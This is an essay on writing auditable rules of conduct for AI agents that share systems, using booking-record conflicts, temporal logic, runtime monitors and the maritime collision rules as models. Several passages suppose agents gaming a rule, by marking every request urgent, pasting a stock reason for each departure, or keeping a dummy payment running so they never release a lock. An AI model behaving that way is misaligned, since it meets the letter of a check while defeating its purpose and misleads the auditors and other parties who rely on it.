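# Standards for how AI systems behave toward other AI systems

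## What makes a rule of conduct auditable

Standards of conduct for AI systems are published rules on how one system must behave toward another. Most of these systems are AI agents, software that pursues a goal for a person or organisation with some freedom in how it does so. Agents with different owners increasingly work in the same booking systems, markets and networks, often with no shared authority to settle conflicts between them. A written rule can replace such an authority only if it is auditable, meaning that an outsider with access to agreed records can decide whether a named party complied.

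Suppose a travel company's agent is trying to move a guest's hotel stay from Tuesday to Wednesday while the hotel's agent is trying to move the same guest to another room because the first one has a leak. Both are editing the same record in a shared reservation system, and whichever agent saves last may overwrite the other's change.

Four kinds of conduct could resolve this conflict. The travel company's agent could yield, which means delaying its own edit so that the hotel's agent can save first. The two companies could have used deconfliction, an arrangement that keeps parties sharing a resource from interfering with each other, by agreeing beforehand that one agent changes dates and the other changes rooms. The travel company's agent could make a handoff, passing the date change and responsibility for completing it to the hotel's agent. Or the hotel's agent could make a refusal, either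 by declining the change because Wednesday is full or by telling the other agent to stay out of the record for now.

Rules of conduct are separate from rules about message format. A format rule might require every change request to carry a booking number, a sender's identifier and a time, in a fixed layout, so that the hotel's software can read it. A conduct rule sets what the hotel's agent must then do about the request. An agent can format every message correctly and still never yield. The distinction matters for protocols such as Agent2Agent, through which agents from different vendors exchange tasks.

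### Standards and the people who check them

A technical standard is a document, usually written by a committee, that sets common requirements for a product, process or service. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, whose members sit on technical committees, comment on drafts and vote. ISO's standards are voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them. The Internet Engineering Task Force does similar work for the internet and publishes its documents in a numbered series called RFCs.

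ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of a guide to writing standards that others can assess, defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A supplier can provide this demonstration itself, as when a plant operator declares that its waste stays under the limit for hazardous materials. A customer can do it by auditing the supplier. An independent body can do it by testing or certifying the product, and an accreditation body may in turn vouch for the certifier's competence and impartiality. ISO does not certify anyone itself, and its *Conformity assessment* web page directs anyone who wants a certificate to an outside firm.

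The guide advises drafters to separate a requirement from the method of assessing it, and to word the requirement so that the supplier, the customer or an independent body could check it. The second part is hard to follow for AI agents. If the evidence of a breach is in a model's internal computation, or in logs that its operator does not share, self-declaration is the only assessment possible.

The wording of a rule also affects whether it can be audited. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), published as RFC 2119, defines the words that internet standards use for obligation. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD lets people ignore an item for valid reasons in particular circumstances, provided they have understood and weighed the full implications. MAY makes an item optional, but software that leaves the option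 out MUST still be able to work with software that includes it. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) added that only the capitalised words carry these meanings.

The difference between MUST and SHOULD matters a great deal to an auditor. An auditor can tell from a log that an agent departed from a SHOULD, but probably not whether anyone weighed the implications first. A standard could require the agent to log its reason for departing, which would give the auditor something to check, though an agent could still pass by pasting in the same stock reason every time. Making every rule a MUST would go against Bradner's guidance, which reserves these words for cases where systems could not otherwise work together or where behaviour could do harm. Bradner's example, a limit on retransmission, is already close to a conduct rule, since a sender that keeps repeating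 itself crowds out everyone else.

### Four conditions

To be auditable, a rule of conduct needs an observable trigger, a duty whose breach someone can determine, an identifiable party, and a record the auditor can trust.

It is easy to choose a trigger that an auditor cannot check. For example, a rule might require an agent to yield once it has detected another agent's claim to the record. Detection leaves no entry in the log, so an agent that detected the claim and carried on produces the same log as an agent that never detected it. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, describes the general problem. In one of its toy systems, a hidden error may or may not occur, and the system outputs the same symbol forever in both cases, so an observer can never tell whether the error occurred. In another, a different symbol always appears two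 steps after the error, so the observer can infer what happened. A drafter can therefore keep a hidden trigger if it reliably leaves a visible mark. Otherwise it is better to pick a different trigger, such as the arrival of the claim in the reservation system.

Identifying the party that acted can be hard when a hotel runs forty agents on one set of credentials, or hires another firm to run them. The log may then show only that someone acting for the hotel saved a change. That is enough to audit a duty that falls on the hotel, but not one that falls on the individual agent.

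A list of messages will often be too little for an auditor to tell whether a rule was followed. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for customer-service agents that run on large language models. The checker keeps a trace of the agent's actions in order, including the inputs and outputs of each tool call. One of the shop's policies was that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The trace may not include the original payment method, so the checker looks it up in the shop's data. An auditor of the two booking agents would likewise need to know the state of the reservation at the time, as well as what each agent said.

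The shop in that experiment is also an easy case, because one owner controls the agent, the checker and the data. When two companies are involved, each log belongs to a company with a stake in the result. If the reservation system kept a log that neither company could edit, that log would be better evidence.

### What a finite log can settle

An auditor can identify a failure to act as a breach only if the rule sets a deadline. Suppose a rule states that "the agent eventually yields", and an hour-long log shows a request with no yielding afterward. The auditor cannot conclude that the agent broke the rule, because it may still yield later, and this would be true even if the log covered a year. If the rule is instead "the agent yields within 2 seconds of the request", the agent has broken it once two seconds pass without yielding.

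Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every continuation β. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β that puts αβ in P. One of their examples is guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets its response. A rule that a system "eventually yields" is a liveness property for the same reason.

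They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which helps in breaking rules into parts. For example, "Wait until the other agent releases the record" splits into "make no edit before the release" and "the release eventually comes". In the booking case, the first part binds the waiting agent and the second binds the agent holding the record. An auditor can catch the waiting agent editing early but can never catch the other agent keeping the record too long.

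A runtime monitor is software that watches a system in operation and flags breaches. The monitors in Bollig's notes give one of three verdicts: true, false or "?". A verdict of true or false is permanent. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that someone watching for "eventually, a good state is reached" can stop as soon as it is reached. So a finite log may be able to confirm a rule that no finite log can refute. The table applies this to yielding.

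| Rule | Can a finite log prove a breach? | Can a finite log prove compliance for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Never edits while the other agent holds the record | Yes | No |
| Yields at least once | No | Yes |
| Every request eventually leads to yielding | No | No |
| Every request leads to yielding within 2 seconds | Yes | No |

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) states that a finite run can reveal that a system violates a safety property but generally cannot prove that the system satisfies it. A certificate based on a clean audit of the 2-second rule therefore means only that auditors found no breach up to the day the log ends.

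Logicians write the last rule in the table as □(A → ◇≤T B), which reads "always, if A then B within T". The box means "always", the diamond means "eventually", and the subscript sets the time allowed. A is the trigger and B is the duty. Without the deadline, no log could show that the rule had been broken, because B might still happen later. The deadline also makes the auditor depend on clocks. Bollig's timed version of the logic assumes that the observer sees the same timestamps as the system. If the two companies' clocks are half a second apart, they can honestly disagree about a lock that one of them released after 1.8 seconds, so the rule has to specify which clock to use. The log also has to run past the deadline, or the verdict stays at "?".

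A rule about the order of actions can be refuted without a deadline, because the forbidden act is itself the breach. Kamath and colleagues tested a policy that a shop's agent must confirm who the customer is before doing anything else. Their formal version allows the agent to open an order only after it has looked the customer up by email and found that this customer owns the order. Across retail and airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to such policies 77.4% of the time without a guardrail, and GPT-5 83.7%. When a checker blocked each non-compliant call before it ran, both reached 100%. Newer models have since replaced these two, but the exact rates matter less than the fact that anyone could compute them, which would be impossible for a policy such as "handle customer data with care."

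Keeping only the rules whose violation a log can show risks rewarding inaction. The newsletter Computer Things observes that a system can satisfy every safety property by doing nothing. Under a code made up entirely of prohibitions, an agent that never handles a booking would get top marks. Duties with deadlines offer some protection, because an agent that ignores a request breaches them when the deadline passes.

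### Rewriting "be considerate"

The sentence "agents should be considerate of each other" has a lower-case "should" and no trigger, and two reasonable people could read the same log and disagree about whether any agent broke it. Making it meet the four conditions takes several steps, and each has a drawback.

The first step is to choose a stand-in, which *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy. The paper's running example is a care robot in a person's home, where asking for the person's assent stands in for respecting their autonomy. Here, yielding can stand in for consideration: "an agent should yield when another agent needs the record more." This rule already leaves out other things a considerate agent might do, such as warning that a room rate is about to expire or not sending the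 same query forty times.

An auditor can't observe whether an agent "needs the record more", so the rule is triggered by a message instead: "an agent should yield when another agent sends it an urgent request for the record." This version doesn't cover an agent that badly needs the record but doesn't ask for it, and noticing such a need unprompted is a large part of what people mean by consideration. It also rewards any agent that marks everything urgent.

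The duty must also be specific. "Should yield" becomes "MUST release its lock on the record within 2 seconds", where the lock is whatever stops others from editing. This removes the agent's discretion, because its reasons no longer count. It is in breach if it takes 2.1 seconds for an excellent reason, but it can wait 1.9 seconds just to be difficult. A stated exception can restore some discretion. The rule language that Calinescu and colleagues use has the form "when A then B within T unless C", and C might be a payment in progress. But agents can exploit an exception like this one. An agent that keeps a small payment running on every record it holds would never have to release its locks.

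The party is now "the agent that holds the lock", under an identifier registered to the company that runs it. What disappears is "each other". Consideration was mutual, and the rule now puts the whole duty on one side of each encounter. Last, the rule names its record, and with that it meets all four conditions:

> When the reservation system delivers an urgent request for a record, the agent holding the lock on that record MUST release the lock within 2 seconds. If a payment on the record is in progress, the agent MUST instead reply "busy" within 2 seconds. The reservation system's log, which neither company can alter, determines who held the lock and when each event occurred.

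Anything the agents arrange outside that log no longer counts, for or against them. Nor does the reason for anything they did.

An auditable rule can still be a bad rule. Calinescu and colleagues started with a rule that a care robot must call for help within four minutes of finding a person on the floor if the person assents, and must not call if the person does not assent. Every term in this rule can be checked, but they found that it would never let the robot call for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. They also found a conflict with a second rule, which required the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the person on the floor had declined help just before the alarm, the robot could not obey both rules.

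The booking rule has a similar gap. Suppose two agents each hold one record and need both. Each sends an urgent request, releases its record within 2 seconds, and takes the one the other has just released, so they have to start again. Both agents follow the rule, but the guest never gets a room. The rule needs a tie-break, a fixed way of deciding who acts when both parties would otherwise act or both would wait. The collision rules for ships provide one in many encounters by giving the two vessels different roles.

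## How ships decide who gives way

Two ships that meet at sea often have different owners and fly different flags, and no controller tells them which should turn. In 1972 governments agreed on common rules, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which sailors call the COLREGs. The current edition is *COLREG* (2026), published by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* prints the same rules with the American variants for rivers and lakes. The COLREGs apply to every vessel on the high seas, and a crew can work out most of its duties by watching the other ship, without exchanging messages.

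### Detecting a risk of collision

The duties to give way begin only when there is a risk of collision. Rule 7 makes the main test the compass bearing, which is the direction of the other ship measured from north. If she is approaching and her bearing does not "appreciably change", the crew must treat the risk as real. The geometry behind this is simple. While both ships hold their course and speed, the bearing changes at the rate

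d × v / r²

where r is the distance between the ships, v is the speed of one relative to the other, and d is the distance by which they will miss each other. If d is zero, the bearing stays fixed and the ships meet.

The word "appreciably" is a problem for an auditor because Rule 7 doesn't say how fast the bearing must change, or at what distance to measure it. Take two ships with a relative speed of 20 knots that will pass one nautical mile apart. When they are 10 miles apart, the bearing changes by about a fifth of a degree per minute, which an officer could easily take for steady. At 2 miles, it changes by almost 5 degrees per minute. In *COLREGS and Uncertainty*, a thread on the mariners' forum gCaptain, one contributor asks whether a ship has to hold its course for another that is 16 miles away and perhaps still below the horizon.

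Rule 7 partly makes up for this by requiring ships to assume the risk exists if there is any doubt. Under the same rule, a changing bearing does not always mean safety, particularly near a very large ship or a tow, because a bearing follows only one point on the other vessel. A tanker's bow may still be a danger when her bridge is drawing clear.

### Who keeps clear

Once there is a risk of collision, Rules 13 to 15 assign roles according to the positions of the two ships. Under Rule 13, a ship that overtakes another must keep clear of it. A ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line straight out from the ship's side. At night, an officer can recognise this position because the other ship's white sternlight is visible but neither of its coloured sidelights is. The overtaking ship must keep clear until it is "finally past and clear",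 so its officer can't draw level and then claim that the ships are now crossing and the other must give way.

Rule 14 covers two power-driven ships meeting head-on. Both must turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. An officer who is unsure whether the meeting is head-on must assume that it is. Similarly, Rule 13 requires an officer who is unsure whether their ship is overtaking another to assume that it is.

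When two power-driven ships are crossing, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way and, if it can, to avoid passing ahead of the other. The booking agents lacked this tie-break. If ship A has ship B to starboard, then B has A to port, so both crews reach the same answer separately. The colours of the sidelights also help. The U.S. Coast Guard's published answers to boaters' questions give the example of an officer who sees a red light to starboard and so knows that their own vessel must give way.

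Rule 18 requires ordinary power-driven ships to keep clear of ships that can't manoeuvre freely. A ship's master decides whether she is restricted in this way, but must announce it with particular lights or shapes. The U.S. Coast Guard explains that if these are missing, other crews assume she is not restricted. Outsiders can check whether the ship showed the signal, though they may be unable to check the master's judgement.

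These roles apply only when the ships can see each other. In fog, when a crew detects another ship by radar alone, Rule 19 applies instead and does not require either ship to hold her course.

### Why the other ship must hold her course

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel, which must keep clear of the other, to take "early and substantial" action. Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough for the other crew to notice by eye or on radar, and crews should avoid a series of small changes. Ten turns of two degrees might take a ship safely past, but the other crew could not tell that it was giving way.

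The other ship is the stand-on vessel, and Rule 17 sets out her duties in three stages.

| Stage | When it begins | What the stand-on vessel does |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The rules require the other vessel to keep clear | Must keep her course and speed |
| May act | It becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action | May manoeuvre to avoid a collision |
| Must act | The give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by her own action alone | Must do whatever will best help to avoid a collision |

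In the first stage, the stand-on vessel breaches its duty if it slows down as a courtesy. Suppose the give-way vessel turns to starboard to pass behind it. If the stand-on vessel then slows down, it will be in the water the other ship was heading for. The duty to hold course and speed lets the give-way crew predict where the stand-on vessel will be. It also keeps the bearing test valid, because the test assumes steady motion.

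In the second stage, a power-driven stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on her port side. If the give-way vessel then acts late, she will probably turn to starboard, and the two ships would be turning toward each other. The give-way vessel must still give way, whatever the other ship does.

The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told American mariners that the new rules would let the stand-on vessel act somewhat earlier than before, but it still called that vessel "privileged" and the give-way vessel "burdened". Today it tells boaters that the rules grant no privileges or rights and only impose responsibilities, with one exception for ships heading downstream in narrow channels on the Great Lakes and certain American rivers. The difference matters in practice because the holder of a right can waive it, but a stand-on captain who waves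 the other ship through has broken Rule 17.

The order of the stages is clear to an auditor, but their timing is vague. Suppose a log shows that a stand-on vessel turned when the ships were two miles apart. The vessel may have broken the duty to hold its course, or it may have used the permission to act. That depends on when the other ship's inaction "became apparent" to the stand-on vessel's officer, which a record of positions doesn't show. When the third stage begins depends on how sharply the other ship can turn, which the stand-on crew can only estimate.

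### The ordinary practice of seamen

Rule 2 contains the main judgement clauses of the COLREGs, which rely on discretion rather than a measurable limit. Its first part does not excuse any ship, owner, master or crew for neglecting a precaution required by the special circumstances of the case or by "the ordinary practice of seamen", meaning what competent mariners would normally do. A captain who followed every other rule may therefore still be at fault. The second part recognises that a crew may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, so breaking a rule may not put the captain at fault.

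The argument for such clauses is that nobody can list every situation in advance. The COLREGs set lights for kayaks and canoes but don't rank them against other vessels, so the U.S. Coast Guard relies on Rule 2 and the idea that they are less able than most other vessels. Fixed numbers would also fit badly because, as the Coast Guard observes, a channel too narrow for two container ships may be wide for two canoes. The factors listed in Rule 6, on safe speed, such as visibility, traffic and stopping distance, are only "among those" a crew must consider. Encounters between three or more ships are another reason to leave some discretion, since one vessel may have to hold course for one neighbour and give way to another.

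The argument against leaving these limits undefined is that people who design or audit autonomous ships need specific numbers. The COLREGs define neither a safe speed nor a safe passing distance, so the designer has to choose them. Suppose one company programs its ships to give way at 3 miles, and another programs its ships to stop waiting for the give-way vessel at 4. Whenever one of the first company's ships had to give way to one of the second's, the second company's ship would start to manoeuvre first, and both companies could defend their figures as good seamanship. In this case, the missing limit makes the ships less safe as well as harder to audit.

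In discussing radar, the U.S. Coast Guard says that if two ships collide, there was obviously a risk of collision beforehand. It leaves open whether the crew could have known sooner, because that depends on the circumstances. An auditor who looks only at collisions will tend to find, in hindsight, that somebody should have acted earlier.

These objections are much stronger against "early" and "ample time" than against the permission to depart from the rules in an emergency. Regulators could set distances for particular classes of ship in open water and still keep Rule 2 for unforeseen cases. A crew that departed from the set distance would then have to justify doing so, which is easier to judge than whether a crew kept a reasonable distance when the rules gave none.

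### Settling blame afterwards

Nobody checks most encounters at sea. After a collision, investigators can use the voyage data recorder, a protected device that large ships must carry. It stores the ship's position, speed and heading, the radar picture and the voices on the bridge. Most large ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System. Shore stations and other ships receive these broadcasts, so neither ship's owner can edit every copy, although the figures still come from the ship's own equipment. According to the *Brief* from ABS, the American ship-classification society, IMO's safety committee introduced a newer radio system as an alternative in May 2026.

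Safety investigators use these records to find causes and prevent similar accidents. Courts decide who is to blame, and they can split the liability between both ships. According to the sailing website Sailtrain, published judgments then guide how people understand the rules.

In February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* and the loaded tanker *Alexandra 1* collided just beyond the end of the dredged channel that serves the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. The *Ever Smart* was leaving port along the channel, and the *Alexandra 1* was moving slowly toward the entrance to pick up a pilot. The tanker had the container ship on her starboard side, so if the crossing rule applied, the tanker had to give way.

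In 2017 the Admiralty Court in London decided that the crossing rule did not apply, because the rule for narrow channels governed the encounter and the tanker had not been on a definite enough course to count as crossing. It put 80% of the liability on the *Ever Smart*, and the Court of Appeal agreed. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Evergreen Marine v Nautical Challenge*. It held that the crossing rule still binds a ship that is waiting to enter a channel and has not begun its final approach, and that a give-way vessel need not be on a steady course if the two ships are closing on a steady bearing. It sent the division of blame back to the Admiralty Court.

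The appeals were about which rule applied rather than where the ships had been. Despite good records, the argument over whether one of the ships had a duty to give way lasted six years. These disputes are tolerable in shipping because collisions are rare, and expensive enough to justify a trial. Software agents that conflict over bookings thousands of times a day would need rules that settle which agent gives way without a trial.

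### A code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) for ships that can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. The code also covers remotely operated ships, and some of these ships will have crews. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). IMO (2026) announced that the code would take effect on 1 July 2026 and remain voluntary for at least two years.

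Under the code, autonomous ships follow the existing COLREGs and have no privilege over conventional ships, so a crew that meets one can expect the usual roles. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) describes the first two parts of the code as prescriptive and the third, which includes navigation, as goal-based. A goal-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the designer. The goal for navigation is "to provide for safe navigation". The next level down contains functional requirements, including compliance with the COLREGs, and the level below that contains "expected performances" for the equipment.

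Under the expected performances for avoiding collisions, the system should assess the risk before it acts, its decisions to change course or speed should be "timely" and within safe operating limits, and its action should not create another intolerable risk. None of these gives a distance or a time, so "timely" gives a designer no more precise guidance than "early" does in Rule 16.

Under the code, logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including any automated decisions. Operators should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to the ship's flag administration and to accident investigators on request. They should also be able to trace software to the entities responsible for it. The logs could help with Rule 17, because a navigation system could record when it concluded that the other ship was not giving way. But that entry would come from the operator's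 own software, and these provisions give the other ship's owner no direct claim to it.

Each ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and able to intervene when necessary. If nobody is on board, the master may work from a control centre on shore. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argued from the draft text that this requirement for human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and doubted whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The requirement is still useful for assigning blame, because the adopted code allows only one master to be responsible at any given time.

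According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, IMO plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO reports that several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept its target but accepted that it may have to revisit the dates.

Before then, governments are supposed to gather evidence in an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May, so the task passed to the committee's next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so there is no outcome as of 5 December. The group's draft instructions include a reporting template for governments, with set data fields, and specifications for a shared data repository.

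## Turning the ship rules into formulas a computer can check

Before a computer can use a log to check whether a ship followed Rule 15, someone has to rewrite the rule as a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2021) was the first paper to write COLREGs rules in temporal logic, the notation used for the 2-second booking rule. It covers power-driven ships in open water with good visibility.

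*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), a paper on road traffic, divides the rewriting of a rule into two steps. Codification puts the sentence into logic. Concretisation gives each term a concrete meaning, which for ships requires someone to supply the numbers that the COLREGs leave out.

### Building the crossing rule

A predicate is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment. In Krasowski and Althoff's version, a ship is the give-way vessel in a crossing when three predicates are true together:

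- The other ship is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to the right of the bow.
- The other ship's heading points to the first ship's left, by between 5 and 175 degrees.
- The ships could collide within 420 seconds if neither changes course or speed.

The third predicate checks whether circles drawn around the two ships would touch. It also compares the distance r between the ships with their relative speed v, because they can collide within 420 seconds only if v × 420 ≥ r. When two ships cross at right angles at 15 knots each, the predicate becomes true when they are about 2.5 nautical miles apart. The formula printed in the paper reverses this inequality, which would count only collisions more than 420 seconds away. The paper's explanation and example make the intended meaning clear, but a programmer who copied the formula would build a monitor that stopped warning as the ships got closer.

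The next step is to add time. The duty begins only if the crossing lasts 60 seconds, which is meant to be long enough for an operator to decide that it will persist. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, revised the rule to read, in outline:

> □ (a crossing begins and lasts 60 s → ◇≤130 s the ship has turned at least 20° to starboard, and ◇60–200 s no collision is possible)

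Times are measured from just before the crossing begins. The ship has 130 seconds to make its turn, and the risk of collision must be gone at some point between 60 and 200 seconds. The 2021 version required only that the ships no longer be crossing, so a ship could have complied by turning until the other was dead ahead, even with the two still on a collision course.

The formula for the give-way vessel is narrower than the COLREGs, which also let the vessel slow down or stop. The formula accepts only a turn, so it would count a ship that stopped in good time as in breach. The formula for the stand-on vessel is too lenient because it doesn't check speed. It forbids a turn of 10 degrees or more, but a vessel that slowed down as a courtesy would pass.

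Software can also apply the formulas before a ship moves. In the 2024 study, Krasowski and Althoff trained a simulated ship by trial and reward, and let it choose only manoeuvres that satisfied the formulas. It never collided or violated a formula in the test encounters. A ship trained and run without this restriction collided in 3.1% of the encounters the researchers had constructed to be critical.

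### The numbers that the rules leave out

The 112.5-degree line comes from Rule 13. Krasowski and Althoff had to choose the numbers below, which they based on the COLREGs and expert knowledge.

| What the rules leave open | Number chosen |
|---|---|
| Where "head-on" ends and "crossing" begins | 5° either side of the bow |
| How near in time a collision must be for the roles to apply | 420 s |
| How long an encounter must last before the duty begins | 60 s |
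| Time allowed for a manoeuvre | 60 s in 2021, 70 s in 2024 |
| How large a turn the give-way vessel must make | 20° |
| How far a stand-on vessel may turn | Less than 10° |
| Safe distance | No collision possible within 300 s |
| Safe speed | Up to 20 m/s in 2021 |
| When an emergency begins | The other ship could reach this ship's path within 180 s |

Some of these choices leave a rule with little effect. For example, the safe-speed formula sets a limit of 20 metres per second, or almost 39 knots, which hardly any cargo ship could exceed.

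Krasowski and Althoff ran the 2021 formulas on radio position reports from nearly 1,300 vessels off the American coast, and about 98% complied with all of them. This is weak evidence of how crews behave in an encounter, because a formula of the form "if A then B" counts as satisfied when A never happens, and ships in open water usually keep well apart. The researchers later searched a month of data from the same areas for critical encounters and found 49.

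Rule 17, on when a stand-on vessel may act and when it must, is the hardest part to put into numbers. In 2021, Krasowski and Althoff considered the last-minute manoeuvre too poorly specified to formalise. Their 2024 version defines when an emergency begins, but they say they cannot formally specify what minimising the risk means. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits based on the time left until the ships are closest. The stand-on vessel must hold its course until 7 minutes remain, may then act, and must act once 5 minutes remain. The other ship should never come within 2 minutes.

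These limits would settle the earlier case of a stand-on vessel that turned when the ships were two miles apart. If the ships were closing at 20 knots, they had 6 minutes left, so the vessel was allowed to turn under the 7-minute limit. Under a 5-minute limit, the same turn would be a breach. Pedersen and colleagues, who work for the classification society DNV, offer their figures only as examples that may vary with the ship and the location.

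A regulator could not choose each number separately, either. Krasowski and Althoff warn that someone must tune the numbers by hand so that a ship can satisfy all the formulas. If the give-way duty begins too late, for example, the emergency rule may take over halfway through a correct turn.

### When two ships disagree about who is overtaking

Suppose ship B is approaching ship A from behind and to the right, and the two are on course to collide. A is pointing due north and measures B at 114 degrees from its bow. This is more than 112.5 degrees, so A concludes that B is overtaking and must keep clear.

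B has to compute the same angle from A's heading. A current is pushing A sideways, so A is moving toward 3 degrees while its bow points to 0. B's software uses the direction of movement as the heading and gets 111 degrees. It therefore classifies the encounter as a crossing with A to port, which makes A the give-way vessel. Both ships now hold their course because each treats the other as the one that must give way.

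Krasowski and Althoff proved that at most one of the encounter roles can apply to a ship at a time, but they assumed that the ship observes the other one without error. If ships A and B have different readings, each can apply the formulas correctly to its own data and still conclude that it is the stand-on vessel.

Rule 13(c) resolves the conflict by requiring a ship in doubt to assume that it is overtaking. B's reading is only 1.5 degrees from the line, so B should treat itself as overtaking and give way. A can keep holding its course. The rule works without any messages between the ships because only the ship coming up from behind has to act on its doubt.

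For software, "doubt" has to be defined as a numerical margin. If the two ships' readings never differ by more than 3 degrees, B should give way as an overtaking vessel whenever it computes 109.5 degrees or more, so that it gives way every time A measures more than 112.5. If B's designer had allowed for an error of only 1 degree, 111 degrees would have fallen outside the margin and B would have held its course. An auditor could not check whether B was "in doubt", but could compare its logged angle with a published margin.

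The margin doesn't help if the readings are the other way round. If A measures 111 degrees and B computes 114, A gives way because it classifies the encounter as a crossing, and B gives way because it classifies it as overtaking. This is probably safer than both ships keeping their course and speed, but B might slow down just as A turns to pass behind it.

A ship's position can also change during the encounter. B may start at 130 degrees from A's bow and, after a change of course or speed, move forward to 100. A formula that used only current positions would then treat the ships as crossing and make A give way instead of B. But under Rule 13(d), an overtaking vessel keeps its duty to give way until it is past and clear. Pedersen and colleagues object that the 2024 formulas may breach this rule, because the formulas let a new duty to give way replace a duty to stand on. To avoid this, the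 software must store the original roles, and the auditor needs a log from the start of the encounter.

### Monitoring with intervals

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, gives each formula a score called its robustness. A positive score means the formula is true, a negative score means it is false, and the distance from zero is the margin. In a simple version, A's reading of 114 degrees would score +1.5 for "B is in the overtaking sector", and B's reading of 111 would score −1.5. If either reading could be wrong by up to 3 degrees, A's score could be anywhere from −1.5 to +4.5, and B's anywhere from −4.5 to +1.5. Both ranges include zero, so neither ship can be sure of its role.

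*Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, August 2026) presents a monitor that computes such intervals while a vessel is moving. The monitor covers crossing and head-on encounters, with scores adapted from *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers ran a model vessel across a laboratory pool about 100 times to measure how the water disturbed it. They added these disturbances to a simulator and used 1,500 simulated runs to work out the region the other vessel might occupy over the next 2.5 seconds. They then used another 1,500 runs to test how reliable the region was, and found with very high confidence that it would contain at least 95% of the paths the vessel could take if conditions stayed the same.

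During a trial, the monitor finds the lowest and highest scores that any position in this region could produce. The vessel turns away as soon as the highest score rises above zero, which means an encounter is possible but perhaps not certain. Rules 7 and 13(c) treat doubt the same way.

Dietrich and colleagues put the monitor in control of a 1-metre model tugboat that met a 2.6-metre model drillship. They compared it with two baselines. One estimated the time to closest approach from the vessels' current positions and speeds. The other applied signal temporal logic to a single predicted path, with no allowance for error. They ran each method 20 times in still water and 20 times in waves of up to 3.5 centimetres. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

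| Method | Encounters detected | Collisions | Average time before turning away, across the four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 39 of 40 | 1 | 2.95 to 4.95 s |
| Single predicted path | 35 of 40 | 5 | 5.50 to 8.64 s |
| Intervals | 40 of 40 | 0 | 4.04 to 5.61 s |

The intervals were clearly better than the single path, particularly for head-on encounters in waves, where the single-path method had three collisions in eight runs. The advantage over time to closest approach is much less certain because it depends on one run. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that their monitor consistently detects encounters earlier than both baselines, but their averages don't support this, since time to closest approach triggered earlier in three of the four settings. They describe some of these triggers as premature and that method as inconsistent.

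They also tested the monitor in simulations without waves or currents. When they made the formula stricter, so that it was true only at the start of an encounter, the monitor still detected every encounter, while the single-path method detected them only sporadically. When they doubled the period over which the monitor looked for a possible collision, from 10 to 20 seconds, the average time before turning away fell from 6.8 to 4.0 seconds. This change had about as much effect as the choice of method did in the pool.

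The trials involved two vessels in an area of about 4 by 7 metres. Cameras tracked both so accurately that the researchers could ignore errors in the tugboat's own position, but a ship at sea would have no such cameras. The trials did not include overtaking, so the disagreement between A and B remains untested. The monitor also covers only the first half of the crossing rule, because it detects when a duty begins but doesn't check whether the ship then meets the deadline.

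A crew can sensibly act when an encounter is only possible, but an auditor who wants to prove a breach should require the lowest score in the interval to be above zero, because only then is it certain that the duty applied. If the interval includes zero, the fair verdict is "?". The log would also have to include the predicted region, because the score depends on it.

### Three or more ships

The COLREGs assign roles to pairs of ships, so a third ship can make the rules impossible to follow. Suppose ship A is overtaking ship B while ship C approaches from B's starboard side. B must hold its course for A and turn for C. Krasowski and Althoff noted this kind of conflict in 2021, and restricted their 2024 study to two ships because the COLREGs do not say how to resolve such conflicts.

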